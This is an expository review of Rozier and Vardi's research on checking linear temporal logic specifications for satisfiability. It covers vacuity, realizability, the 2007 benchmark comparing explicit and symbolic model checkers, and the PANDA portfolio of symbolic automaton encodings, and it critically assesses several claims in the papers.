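# Kristin Yvonne Rozier and Moshe Vardi on checking temporal logic specifications for satisfiability

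## What the satisfiability check tests and what it misses

To verify a system formally, engineers need a mathematical model of it and a specification, which is a set of requirements written as logical formulas. Both the system and the specification can contain mistakes. Satisfiability checking finds two kinds of faulty requirement, those that no behaviour of any system could meet and those that every behaviour meets. In 2007 Kristin Yvonne Rozier and Moshe Vardi proposed it as a routine step for requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). Rozier heads the Laboratory for Temporal Logic in Aerospace Engineering at Iowa State University and earlier spent 14 years as a research scientist at NASA, according to the university's profile, *Kristin Yvonne Rozier*. Vardi joined Rice University in 1993 and shared a 2023 award with Pierre Wolper for their 1986 paper on verifying programs using automata,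 according to Rice's *Computer Science's Vardi wins four prestigious scientific awards* (2023).

LTL is a logic for statements about how facts change over time. The basic facts, or atomic propositions, are things like "request" and "grant", each true or false at every time step. A trace is an infinite sequence that fixes, for each step, which of them are true. The usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) combine facts within a step, and temporal operators reach across steps:

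- "next p" holds at step i if p holds at step i + 1;
- "eventually p" holds at step i if p holds at some step j ≥ i;
- "always p" holds at step i if p holds at every step j ≥ i;
- "p until q" holds at step i if q holds at some step j ≥ i and p holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. "Eventually" includes the present step, and "p until q" holds immediately if q is already true. Both details cause problems discussed below.

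The standard example is "always (request → eventually grant)", which means that every request is eventually granted. A trace with a request at step 3 and a grant at step 7 satisfies it, provided every later request is also eventually granted. A trace with no requests also satisfies it, because an implication with a false left side is true.

Model checking automatically tests whether every trace of a system model satisfies a formula. If a trace does not, the tool prints it as a counterexample.

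### When a pass carries no information

When a formula fails, the model checker gives the engineer a counterexample to study. Kupferman (2006) observed in *Sanity checks in formal verification* that most tools offer nothing beyond a positive answer when the formula holds, although the model or the formula may still be wrong. Suppose a mistake in the model of a bus arbiter keeps requests from ever reaching it. "Always (request → eventually grant)" then holds even if the arbiter can never grant anything. This is called vacuous satisfaction, which means that the formula holds in the model for an uninteresting reason. Vacuity checkers look for it by mutation, replacing part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and running the model checker again. Here, replacing "eventually grant" with "false" produces "always not request". The model also satisfies this formula, so granting played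 no part in the original result.

Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues (2005), in *Regular Vacuity*, quote the verification group at IBM Haifa, which found that 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. The group also found that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

Vacuity in this sense concerns a formula together with a model, but a formula can also be useless by itself. A valid formula is true of every trace, so every model passes it. An unsatisfiable formula is true of no trace, so every model fails it, and an engineer who trusts the formula will keep trying to fix the model even though no change can make it satisfy the formula. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so one procedure can find both defects.

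### The three-part check and its premises

Rozier, in *Specification* (2016), a paper on specification as the bottleneck of formal methods, gives the recommendation in full. Before using a specification, engineers should test the following for satisfiability:

1. each formula φ;
2. its negation ¬φ;
3. the conjunction of all the formulas that describe the same system.

The separate tests of each formula φ on the list are logically redundant, because if the conjunction is satisfiable, so is each formula in it. They mainly help to locate the fault when the conjunction is unsatisfiable. The tests of the negations are necessary, because a valid requirement adds no constraint to the conjunction, so testing the conjunction cannot reveal it.

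The premises of the argument for the check are that a valid or unsatisfiable requirement is due to an error, that ordinary vacuity checks miss some of these errors, and that the test's computational complexity is no higher than that of the model checking engineers already do.

LTL satisfiability and LTL model checking are both PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can solve them with memory that grows polynomially in the size of the input, and that no problem solvable this way is harder. An ordinary model checker can run the satisfiability test if it is given a model that allows every trace. But two problems in the same complexity class can still take different amounts of time and memory in practice. In *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, Rozier and Vardi (2011) point out that satisfiability checking involves much larger formulas, because it has to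 deal with whole sets of requirements at once.

Rozier and Vardi (2007) wrote in *LTL satisfiability checking* that the vacuity checks of the time did not catch valid formulas. For example, "always (grant → eventually grant)" cannot fail. A checker that mutates one occurrence at a time will try "always (grant → false)" and "always (true → eventually grant)". Both fail in a model where grant is true at step 0 and never again, so the checker reports a meaningful pass for the original formula.

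*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008), by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, however, starts from another definition of vacuity, which Armoni, Vardi and colleagues had published in 2003. Under this definition, a formula is vacuous if it still holds when all occurrences of a subformula are replaced at once with a new proposition x, however x varies over time. "Always (x → eventually x)" holds however x varies, so a checker of this type flags the formula. It would also flag any other valid formula, because renaming a proposition cannot make a valid formula false. The 2007 claim is therefore right about the one-occurrence method but too broad for vacuity checking in general.

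The satisfiability check's remaining advantage over a vacuity check is mostly that it can run earlier. A vacuity check starts only after a model has satisfied the formula, so it never runs on an unsatisfiable one. In property-based design, engineers write the requirements before anyone has built a model, so they can't yet run a vacuity check, but they can check satisfiability because it requires only the formulas.

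### Is a valid requirement always a mistake?

Rozier and Vardi wrote in 2007 that a valid property is "certainly due to an error". Their example is "always (b1 → eventually b2)", where b1 and b2 are Boolean combinations of facts within a single step. If b1 and b2 are logically equivalent, b2 is true at every step where b1 is true. Since "eventually" includes the present, the formula is valid. Nobody would write this knowingly, but the equivalence is easy to overlook when b1 and b2 are long expressions over a dozen signals.

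Fisman and colleagues give an example of a beginner's mistake. The requirement in English is that once the signal "error" is on, it stays on forever. The beginner writes "always (error → (error until error))". The "until" is satisfied as soon as "error" is on, so the formula is a tautology, and a system whose error signal turns on and off will pass. The correct formula is "always (error → always error)".

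Both cases are plainly errors, but a formula can be redundant without being a mistake. Suppose a company generates requirements from a template for a family of products, and in one product the expressions for b1 and b2 happen to coincide. The requirement has no effect in that product but still constrains the others. Fisman and colleagues defend a related kind of redundancy, in which a designer may keep a formula even though a simpler one is equivalent, because later refinements will make its parts differ.

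There is little evidence on how often this happens. The IBM figure of 20% counts passes that were vacuous in a particular model, not formulas that were logically valid. The two are easy to confuse because Schuppan (2015), in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*, quotes the same group as calling the formulas that passed vacuously "trivially valid". Fisman and colleagues also cite an analysis of a real hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant. But a formula can follow from the others in its set without being valid, and the three-part check does not detect such formulas.

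The claim that a valid formula "must be an error" is too strong, but the recommendation needs only a weaker one. A valid requirement excludes no behaviour, so a pass is no evidence about the system, whatever the reason the formula is there, and it should not be counted among the verified requirements. If the alarm turns out to be harmless, checking it takes only the time needed to read one formula. Current practice fits this weaker claim. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, the documentation of a commercial verifier for smart contracts, describes a basic mode that tests for vacuity and trivial invariants, and warns that not all rules flagged by the advanced mode are incorrect. The stronger claim does hold for unsatisfiable requirements, since no system with any behaviour can meet one.

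In their 2011 paper, Rozier and Vardi return to "always (b1 → eventually b2)" and correctly note that it is valid if b2 is a tautology. They also say that it is unsatisfiable if b2 is a contradiction, which is usually wrong. If b2 can never be true, neither can "eventually b2", so the formula reduces to "always not b1". Any trace in which b1 stays false satisfies that, and such a trace exists unless b1 is a tautology. The slip matters a little more than a misprint because the formula is obviously defective (it requires a response that cannot occur) and yet passes the check. Both "always not b1" and its negation, "eventually b1", are satisfiable for any b1 that can be either true or false.

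### A conflict that passes

The same thing can happen between two requirements that are each sensible, such as "always (request → eventually grant)" and "always not grant". Each is satisfiable, and so is each negation, because a request that is never granted violates the first requirement and any grant violates the second. The conjunction is also satisfiable, since a trace with no requests and no grants meets both requirements. The pair therefore passes all the tests, even though together the requirements mean "never a request and never a grant", which is unlikely to be what someone specifying a request-and-grant protocol intended.

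Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, describe this pattern in automotive requirements. One requirement specifies what an assist function must do once a button has been pressed for more than 5 seconds, and another forbids pressing the button for more than 3. A system can satisfy both, so the set is consistent, and Post and colleagues conclude that consistency is too weak a standard. They checked more than 200 requirements from ten components of Bosch projects. Their check cleared eight components, found one vacuity, and could not handle the remaining component. That is a low yield, but they believe such conflicts are frequent during drafting and that manual review removes most of them.

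Several other checks treat the request-and-grant pair differently:

| Check | What it needs | Result for the pair | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part satisfiability check | formulas | passes | PSPACE-complete |
| Satisfiability with "eventually request" added | formulas and a scenario | fails | PSPACE-complete |
| Vacuity | formulas and a model | flags every model that satisfies the pair | in PSPACE |
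| Inherent vacuity | formulas | flags the pair | in PSPACE |
| Realizability | formulas, divided into inputs and outputs | fails | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Coverage | formulas and a model | both signals count as covered | depends on the definition |

The simplest remedy is another satisfiability check, with "eventually request" added to the pair. The conjunction is unsatisfiable, because the request requires a simultaneous or later grant, which the ban rules out. Schuppan treats this as a general way to examine a specification. Conjoining a scenario with the requirements and testing the result shows whether they permit it. In one of Schuppan's examples, one requirement is that three grants in succession follow each request, and another forbids two grants in a row. The check finds the conflict only once "eventually request" is added. Somebody has to think of the scenario, but for requirements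 of the form "always (trigger → response)" a tool could try the obvious candidate, "eventually trigger", for each requirement in turn. The added formula should be removed after the check, because it would otherwise require every run of the system to contain a request.

Ordinary vacuity checking also exposes the conflict between the two requirements, but only after somebody has built a model. If requests occur in the model, it will fail one requirement or the other, and the engineer will get a counterexample. If they don't, the model will pass, and the vacuity checker will report that "eventually grant" did not affect the result.

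Inherent vacuity removes that dependence. Fisman and colleagues call a formula inherently vacuous if replacing some subformula with a freely varying x leaves an equivalent formula. They prove that this happens exactly when every system that satisfies the formula satisfies it vacuously. In the request-and-grant pair, "eventually grant" is such a subformula, because replacing it with "false" changes nothing given the ban. The definition also covers contradictions and tautologies, so applying it to each formula and to the conjunction finds everything the three-part check finds and more. Checking for inherent vacuity also reduces to satisfiability. For each subformula, the tool tests whether some trace satisfies the original formula and violates the mutated version.

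Checking for inherent vacuity takes more queries than checking satisfiability and gives less conclusive warnings. Suppose one requirement is that a task eventually finishes whenever the system is in mode A, another is the same for mode B, and a third is that the system is always in one of the two modes. An inherent vacuity check flags this set because the task must finish again and again regardless of the mode. The designer may have good reason to leave the set unchanged, for instance because a third mode will be added later. It is much harder to justify leaving a satisfiability failure unfixed.

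A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever inputs the environment supplies, whereas satisfiability requires only that some trace satisfy it. Rozier and Vardi explain the contrast in terms of closed and open systems. A closed system receives nothing from outside, so a designer can meet the pair of requirements by never having a request. If request is an input, the designer can't rule it out. The pair is then unrealizable, because once the environment issues a request, the system must either grant it, which breaks the ban, or withhold the grant forever, which leaves the request unanswered.

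Checking realizability is a stronger test of the conjunction, but it takes far more computation. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows as a double exponential in the length of the specification. It also doesn't replace the whole three-part check, because every system realizes a valid formula and only the test of the negation will find it. It can also reject reasonable requirements. If an engineer adds an assumption about the environment as another conjunct, the specification restricts the inputs, and no system can guarantee that its environment will comply.

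Coverage reverses vacuity checking by mutating the system instead of the specification. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, count a part of a system as uncovered if verification would still succeed no matter what replaced it. Coverage is good at finding missing requirements, and it would expose a specification made up only of valid formulas, because such a specification covers nothing. But it does badly on the request-and-grant pair. In a model with no requests and no grants, switching on either signal at any reachable step breaks a requirement, so both signals count as fully covered even though the system never does anything.

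## Using model checkers as satisfiability solvers: the 2007 benchmark

Rozier and Vardi turn a model checker into a satisfiability solver with a universal model, which allows every possible trace over the atomic facts. To test a formula φ, the engineer runs the model checker on the universal model M and the negated formula ¬φ. The argument is short:

1. M satisfies ¬φ exactly when every trace of M satisfies ¬φ.
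2. Every possible trace is a trace of M, so M satisfies ¬φ exactly when ¬φ is valid.
3. ¬φ is valid exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.
4. Therefore M fails to satisfy ¬φ exactly when φ is satisfiable.

When M fails the check against ¬φ, the tool prints a counterexample, a trace on which ¬φ is false. Since φ is true on that trace, the engineer also gets an example of behaviour that the requirement allows. For example, if φ is "next (a until b)", the tool checks its negation against a model in which a and b change freely, and it may print a trace in which b is true at step 1. To find out whether φ is valid, the engineer checks M against φ itself, and φ is valid if M passes. All three parts of the check are therefore ordinary model-checking runs.

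### How explicit and symbolic tools run the test

Given ¬φ, a model checker negates it and translates the result, φ, into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite trace if some run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The tool combines the automaton with the model and searches for a trace that both allow. The universal model allows every trace, so the search succeeds if the automaton accepts at least one. The automaton does so if some path from its initial state leads to a cycle that contains an accepting state.

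The difficulty is that the number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, Rozier and Vardi's formula E(n) means "eventually p1, and eventually p2, and so on up to pn". Its automaton has to track which of the n facts have already occurred, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities.

Explicit tools build these states one by one, while symbolic tools describe them with Boolean variables and constraints. For "eventually p", a symbolic tool can introduce a variable e, meaning that "eventually p" holds now, and require that e is true exactly when p is true now or e is true at the next step. This alone would let e stay true forever while p never happened, so the tool adds a fairness constraint that p is true or e is false at infinitely many steps. E(n) then needs n such variables, and the tool doesn't have to list their 2ⁿ combinations. The translation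 takes time linear in the length of the formula. The search can still take a lot of time or memory, because it works on sets of states stored as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). These are compact graphs for Boolean functions, and their size depends strongly on the order of the variables.

The universal model is easy to write for a symbolic tool because it just declares the variables and leaves them unconstrained. For SPIN, a widely used explicit model checker, Rozier and Vardi wrote a loop that picks one of the 2ⁿ truth assignments at each step. With eight variables, the program had 300 lines, while a version that set each variable separately would have had 38. SPIN also assigns starting values to variables when a program declares them, which constrains the first step of a trace, so they put "next" in front of every formula to skip that step.

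### The tools and the formulas

Developers had mostly tested LTL translators on small formulas. In *Symbolic LTL Compilation for Model Checking*, Rozier and Vardi argue that such formulas are too easy to represent the conjunction of all the properties in a specification. Their benchmark therefore uses formulas that can be made arbitrarily large. They ran it in autumn 2006 on a cluster at Rice, with a limit of four hours per formula.

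Rozier and Vardi tested essentially every publicly available explicit translator. Each one turned the formula into an automaton, which SPIN then searched together with the universal model. They also tested two symbolic tools, CadenceSMV and NuSMV, both descended from Carnegie Mellon's original SMV model checker. Rozier and Vardi count eleven translation algorithms from nine research tools, which is consistent with nine explicit implementations (some of them packaged together) plus these two. The 2007 abstract lists only CadenceSMV and NuSMV as symbolic tools. The 2010 journal version, the source of the details here, adds a third, SAL-SMC from SRI.

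The formulas came from three sources. Rozier and Vardi generated the random formulas in sets of 250, with one to three variables and lengths from 5 to 65, or up to 200 in some two-variable runs. On average, half of the operators were temporal. Most of these formulas were satisfiable, and many could be simplified a good deal before translation, which favoured tools with good rewriting rules.

Rewriting does not help with the counter formulas. Each of them describes an n-bit binary counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 and wraps around forever. One fact, the marker, is true at the first step of each block of n steps. Another carries the bits of the current value, lowest bit first. For n = 2 the trace repeats after eight steps:

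| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value | 0 | | 1 | | 2 | | 3 | |

The counter formula is a conjunction of four rules. The marker repeats with period n. The first n bits are 0. If the lowest bit of a value is 0, it becomes 1 in the next value and the other bits stay the same. If the lowest bit is 1, every bit up to and including the first 0 flips, and the rest stay the same. Exactly one trace satisfies all four rules, so the experimenters know every bit of the correct answer in advance. Rozier and Vardi wrote the formula in four ways, with or without an extra variable for the carry, and with the "next" operators nested or written separately. Nesting makes the length of the formula grow linearly with n instead of quadratically.

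Rozier and Vardi give the minimum size of the automaton as n·2ⁿ + 1 states, or nine for two bits. The n·2ⁿ states cover 2ⁿ values of n bits each, and the extra one is an initial state that keeps the automaton from accepting the empty string. Duret-Lutz (2014), in *LTL translation improvements in Spot 1.0*, gives n·2ⁿ states in a simple loop. This looks right, since a Büchi automaton reads only infinite traces and so never the empty string. The difference of one state doesn't affect the experiment. The important point is the automaton's growth, from 8 states at two bits to 10,240 at ten.

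The carry version printed in the journal contains a more interesting mistake. Its last rule requires that whenever the carry is true, it is also true at the next step, and that it is false at the next step if the bit at that step is 0. Once the carry becomes true, it must therefore stay true, and no later bit can be 0. But the carry becomes true when the counter reaches 1, and the lowest bit of the next value, 2, is 0, so the printed formula is unsatisfiable. Rozier and Vardi checked the tools' output against the correct counting trace, so the formulas they ran were presumably different, but a satisfiability check of the printed formula would have caught the mistake.

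The remaining formulas follow eight patterns that Geldenhuys and Hansen had used to evaluate explicit algorithms. One is E(n), and another, U(n), nests "until" to the left, as in "((p1 until p2) until p3)".

### What the runs showed

Most explicit tools ran out of time or crashed before reaching ten-bit counters, and only a few got past eight bits. SPOT, a C++ library, was the only explicit tool that came close to the symbolic tools. On random formulas, most explicit tools failed before length 60. SPOT and LTL2BA, a translator written in C, routinely handled length 150, while CadenceSMV and NuSMV went past 200 in a few seconds. No explicit tool could handle U(10), but the two SMV tools reached U(20).

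SPOT translated E(8) in 0.88 seconds into an automaton with 258 states and 6,817 transitions, but the explicit model checker SPIN took 41.75 seconds to analyse it. For E(9), SPOT took 2.88 seconds to produce 514 states and 20,195 transitions, and SPIN crashed while compiling the result. The automata had only two states more than the minimum of 2ⁿ, so reducing the number of states further would have gained almost nothing. The number of transitions was the larger problem. Across any transition, each of the n facts has either occurred before, occurs now, or has yet to occur, which gives 3ⁿ cases. SPOT's transition counts are exactly 3ⁿ + 2ⁿ, so each additional fact roughly triples the transitions, while the number of states roughly doubles.

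This case is also hard to reconcile with Rozier and Vardi's claim that the exponential size of their SPIN program cannot have affected the results. Their reason is that the explicit tools' timeouts and errors all occurred during translation, but SPOT had finished translating E(9) when SPIN crashed. The search engine was therefore the limit for the best explicit translator on this family. In a footnote, Rozier and Vardi suggest that SPOT's own search algorithm would be interesting to try instead.

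Across many thousands of formulas, every explicit tool, including SPOT, gave at least one wrong verdict, which is worse than crashing. Rozier and Vardi found no wrong verdicts from the symbolic tools. Some errors were blatant. For example, the translator TMP built an automaton of the same size for E(n) at every n. Other errors arose from combining a translator with SPIN. If a translator finds that a formula is unsatisfiable and writes out an automaton with no states, SPIN treats the empty file as no restriction, and the combination behaves like the universal model. Rozier and Vardi counted an empty automaton as the answer "unsatisfiable", which was generous to the translators that produced one without any message.

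The evidence that the symbolic tools were always right is very good for the counters, because there is only one correct trace. For random formulas, Rozier and Vardi treated the symbolic tools' verdict as correct because these tools always agreed. But CadenceSMV and NuSMV share an ancestor and use the same published translation from LTL, so an error in that translation could make both wrong in the same way. SAL-SMC translates formulas differently, so its agreement is stronger evidence. A "satisfiable" answer also comes with a trace that anyone can check against the formula, but there is no comparable check for an "unsatisfiable" answer, which is the one engineers most need to trust.

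Rozier and Vardi also found that smaller automata did not mean faster checking. Almost all research on translation had focused on reducing the number of states. On random formulas, the Java tool LTL2Buchi produced the most compact automata, and SPIN analysed them faster than SPOT's and LTL2BA's. But LTL2Buchi took so long to produce them that it was slower overall. On the counters, the tools produced automata of similar size, but their run times differed dramatically. Rozier and Vardi attributed much of this to engineering, such as translators written in Perl or Python and poor memory management, and judged SPOT the only explicit translator of industrial quality.

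### How far "symbolic beats explicit" carries

SPOT, an explicit tool, beat every symbolic tool on the three-variable counters of linear length. SAL-SMC, a symbolic tool, stopped at eight bits on all the counters, exiting with the message "vector too large" when the state space went from 2,048 to 4,608 states, and it did similarly on the patterns. Up to that point, its run times were about the same as those of the fastest explicit tools. The advantage that Rozier and Vardi report for symbolic tools is therefore an advantage of CadenceSMV and NuSMV over a range of translators that all relied on SPIN. This result was useful for choosing a tool in 2007, but it is weaker evidence about the symbolic and explicit approaches themselves. The ranking also changed later. A short history in the slides *SAT-Based Explicit LTL Reasoning*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2016), puts an explicit solver in the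 lead in 2013 and a symbolic one based on propositional satisfiability (SAT) solving ahead of it in 2015.

Two years earlier, Sebastiani, Tonetta and Vardi had reported the opposite finding in *Symbolic Systems, Explicit Properties* (2005). The paper compared ways of handling the formula in symbolic model checking, using nine properties and scalable models of a petrol station and a stack. Building the property's automaton explicitly, then combining it with the symbolic model, was always faster than the purely symbolic method. The results are compatible because the automata in the 2005 experiments had only 4 to 32 states. Building and minimising such an automaton takes very little time and makes every step of the search through a large system faster. Satisfiability checking has essentially no system to search, only the formula, and minimising the formula's automaton can take longer than searching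 it. An engineer might reasonably use a symbolic translation to check the requirements and an explicit one to verify the system against them.

The choice of formulas is a more serious limitation. The counter formulas are all satisfiable by design, and so are the eight patterns, since a trace on which all the facts are always true satisfies each of them. Any unsatisfiable formulas in the benchmark must therefore be random ones, and most of the random formulas were satisfiable at every length. A solver can show that a formula is satisfiable by finding one trace that satisfies it, but to show that a formula is unsatisfiable it has to rule out every trace. Fast times on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform on unsatisfiable specifications, which need the check most.

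Schuppan and Darmawan (2011), in *Evaluating LTL Satisfiability Solvers*, made a much broader comparison, covering three classes of solver: reduction to model checking; tableau methods, which split a formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on; and temporal resolution, which derives consequences from the formula until it reaches a contradiction or can derive nothing new. No solver was best on every problem. Solvers that focus on finding a trace did well where those that use resolution or compute whole sets of states did badly, and vice versa. Schuppan and Darmawan therefore looked at portfolios, in which several solvers run on the same problem and the first answer is used. Even a simple combination of two solvers solved more instances than one alone.

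By then, a new algorithm was faster than NuSMV on most kinds of formula. De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues presented a prototype of it in *Antichains* in 2008. The prototype reads a trace step by step and tracks the obligations that the rest of the trace must meet. If one set of obligations contains another, any continuation that meets the larger set also meets the smaller, so the tool can discard the larger one (with some bookkeeping for "eventually"). They compared the prototype with NuSMV because Rozier and Vardi had found NuSMV so strong. The prototype was more than 60 times faster on the specification of a lift with more than seven floors, and at least 50 times faster on formulas about a mutual exclusion protocol. On random formulas of length 100, going from two variables to four multiplied NuSMV's time by seven and added 8% to the prototype's.

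NuSMV outperformed the prototype only on the Rozier–Vardi counters. A counter has a single possible future, so the sets of obligations are never comparable and the prototype cannot discard any of them. De Wulf and colleagues call this case "pathological and maybe not very interesting". They have a point, since few requirements resemble a binary counter, but the counters are still used as a stress test. The manual for Spot's formula generator, *GENLTL*, still lists all four versions.

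De Wulf and colleagues ran NuSMV with its default options, and neither tool reordered its BDD variables. Other settings might have changed NuSMV's times considerably, so the 60-fold difference may not come from the algorithms alone. The same caution applies to the 2006 comparisons with NuSMV. By the end of 2007, Rozier and Vardi were already varying the normal form, the encoding and the variable order, using their own translator as a front end to the two SMV tools.

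## PANDA: thirty ways to encode a formula

In 2011 Rozier and Vardi presented PANDA, short for "Portfolio Approach to Navigate the Design of Automata". PANDA can encode a formula's Büchi automaton in 30 ways. It runs the model checker CadenceSMV on several of these encodings in parallel and takes the first answer. Rozier and Vardi tried many encodings because a smaller symbolic description of an automaton is not necessarily faster to search.

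### The standard encoding

CadenceSMV and NuSMV both use an encoding that Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi published in 1997, which Rozier and Vardi call CGH. It is a more general version of the scheme described above for "eventually p":

1. Rewrite the formula so that its only operators are "not", "or", "next", "until" and "eventually". For example, "always p" becomes "not eventually not p".
2. Declare a Boolean variable for each subformula "next g". For each "g until h", also declare one for "next (g until h)". Every other subformula is a Boolean combination of these variables and the atomic facts. In particular, "g until h" is true now if h is true now, or if g and "next (g until h)" are both true now.
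3. Add a transition constraint for each variable, so that "next g" is true at a step exactly when g is true at the following step.
4. Add a fairness constraint for each "g until h", so that at infinitely many steps either "g until h" is false or h is true.

CadenceSMV then looks for an infinite path that starts where the whole formula is true and meets every fairness constraint.

### What PANDA varies

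Some of PANDA's encodings first put the formula in negation normal form by pushing negations inwards until they apply only to atomic facts. This requires one more operator, "release". "p release q" means that q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never holds. "Not (p until q)" then becomes "(not p) release (not q)".

Another change is to base acceptance on transitions instead of states. An ordinary Büchi automaton accepts a trace if its run visits certain states infinitely often. SPOT, the best explicit translator in the 2007 benchmark, builds automata whose runs must instead take certain transitions infinitely often, which can make the automata much smaller. In the symbolic version, each "g until h" gets a variable u and a promise variable P. If u is true, then either h is true now, or g and P are true now and u is true at the next step. P means that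 h must still become true, and the fairness constraint requires P to be false infinitely often. Whenever P is false, u can be true only if h is true at that step.

Rozier and Vardi also loosened the constraints. CGH uses two-way constraints, which they call "fussy", in which a variable is true exactly when its subformula is true. Their "sloppy" encoding requires only that the subformula be true when the variable is true. If the variable is false, the subformula can be either true or false. The looser constraints often have smaller BDDs.

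Sloppy constraints are safe only in negation normal form. For example, "not (a until b)" is false on a trace where a is true at steps 0 and 1 and b first becomes true at step 1, because "a until b" is true there. With a sloppy constraint, however, the tool could set the variable for "a until b" to false and wrongly accept the trace. Promise variables allow the same error even with two-way constraints, because setting P to false at step 0 makes u false. In negation normal form no temporal operator is negated, so setting one of these variables to false never helps to satisfy the formula.

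The last choice is the order of the BDD variables. A BDD for "each aᵢ equals bᵢ" grows linearly with the number of pairs if each aᵢ is next to its bᵢ in the order, and exponentially if all the a's come first. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools use heuristics. PANDA builds a graph whose nodes are the encoding's variables and whose edges follow the formula's parse tree. It then has five ways to put the nodes in order:

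- The naive order is a depth-first walk from the top of the formula.
- MCS-MAX and MCS-MIN start from the node with the most or the fewest neighbours, then repeatedly add the node with the most neighbours already in the order.
- LEXP ranks the remaining nodes by which of their neighbours are already in the order, and LEXM also considers nodes connected through others that are still waiting.

CadenceSMV's default order is a sixth option.

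Boolean normal form, which CGH uses, works only with state-based automata and fussy constraints. Negation normal form works with either type of automaton and either type of constraint, which gives four more combinations. These five combinations and six variable orders make 30 encodings, one of which is CGH with the default order.

### One formula in two encodings

Rozier and Vardi's example is "(next a) and (b until not a)". The state-based encoding has variables n1 for "next a" and n2 for "next (b until not a)". Let U be short for "a is false, or b and n2 are true", which is the condition for "b until not a" to hold now. The sloppy version requires the following:

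- n1 and U are true at step 0.
- If n1 is true, a is true at the next step.
- If n2 is true, U is true at the next step.
- At infinitely many steps, U is false or a is false.

The transition-based encoding has variables f for the whole formula, u for "b until not a", and the promise P:

- f is true at step 0.
- If f is true, u is true now and a is true at the next step.
- If u is true, then a is false now, or b and P are true now and u is true at the next step.
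- P is false at infinitely many steps.

Here is a trace that satisfies the formula, with values for the variables that meet both sets of constraints:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| n1 (state-based) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n2 (state-based) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f (transition-based) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u (transition-based) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
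| P (transition-based) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From step 2 on, a is false, so "b until not a" is true. Fussy constraints would therefore force n2 to be 1 from step 2 on and u to be 1 from step 3 on. Sloppy constraints allow either value.

If a and b were both true forever, "not a" would never be true and the formula would be false. Both encodings reject that trace, the state-based one because U would stay true while a was never false, and the transition-based one because P could never become false.

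Apart from the promises, the transition-based encoding and CGH each need two variables in this example, although Rozier and Vardi write that the transition-based encoding needs fewer. The promise brings the transition-based total to three. That encoding can save variables on formulas with "always eventually", which it treats as a single operator.

### No encoding won everywhere

Rozier and Vardi tested the encodings on 4 families of counter formulas, 9 families of patterns and 60,000 random formulas, with CadenceSMV doing the search. They also ran CadenceSMV's own translation on the same formulas. The verdicts always agreed. The fastest encodings were as follows:

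| Formulas | Normal form | Automaton | Constraints | Variable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-variable counters | negation | state-based | fussy | LEXP, or MCS-MAX for linear length |
| 3-variable counters | negation | transition-based | fussy | LEXP, or MCS-MAX for linear length |
| "Until" or "release" nested to the left | negation | transition-based | sloppy | LEXP |
| Other patterns | negation | mostly state-based | sloppy | naive or LEXP |
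| Random | mostly negation | mostly state-based | either | mostly naive or default |

Even Boolean normal form was sometimes faster than negation normal form. On one random formula, its best encoding was more than four times as fast as the best one in negation normal form.

Seven of the 30 encodings were never the fastest, according to the paper. Four of them use LEXM, and the other three are transition-based with an MCS order. But one of the seven combines negation normal form, a transition-based automaton, fussy constraints and MCS-MAX, which is the best choice for 3-variable counters of linear length according to the paper's other findings, so one of these claims must be wrong.

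On the 3-variable counters, CadenceSMV's own translation ran out of memory after 10,240 states, while PANDA's best encoding reached 491,520. An n-bit counter needs about n·2ⁿ states, so this is an improvement from 10 bits to 15. On the patterns that nest "until" or "release" to the left, CadenceSMV's time grew exponentially with the number of variables, while PANDA's did not in tests with hundreds of variables.

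The best encoding for a pattern or counter stayed the same as the formula grew. But Rozier and Vardi could not predict which encoding would be best from simple statistics such as the number of each operator. The best encoding for a pattern was often not the best for a random formula with the same operators. If nobody can tell in advance which encoding will be fast, it makes sense to run them all as a portfolio.

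PANDA has an advantage in the comparison with CadenceSMV because it uses many processors and CadenceSMV uses one. Each test also had a machine to itself, so the times don't include any slowdown from competition for memory. If 23 encodings (the 30 without the seven losers) shared one processor equally, PANDA would take about 23 times as long as its fastest encoding. It would be slower than CadenceSMV wherever that encoding was less than 23 times as fast as CadenceSMV. But an exponential improvement eventually exceeds any fixed factor. The jump from 10 to 15 bits also came from a single encoding, so an engineer who already knew which one to use would need only one processor.

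CadenceSMV has an advantage in the comparison because it simplifies formulas before translating them. PANDA doesn't, and Rozier and Vardi expected that adding this step could make it faster. The evidence that better encodings exist is strong, but the case for running all the encodings is weaker when processors are scarce.

### Explicit automata for safety properties

Rozier and Vardi returned to explicit automata in 2012, this time for model checking. *Deterministic Compilation of Temporal Safety Properties in Explicit State Model Checking* deals with safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A finite beginning of a trace, called a bad prefix, is enough to show that such a property has failed, so the model checker can use an automaton that reads finite sequences and accepts exactly the bad prefixes.

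Rozier and Vardi made this automaton deterministic, so that each sequence has only one run. SPIN then only has to search through the system's choices, not the automaton's. Making the automaton deterministic can in theory add a second exponential to its size, but in practice it can also make the automaton smaller, because deterministic automata can be minimised efficiently.

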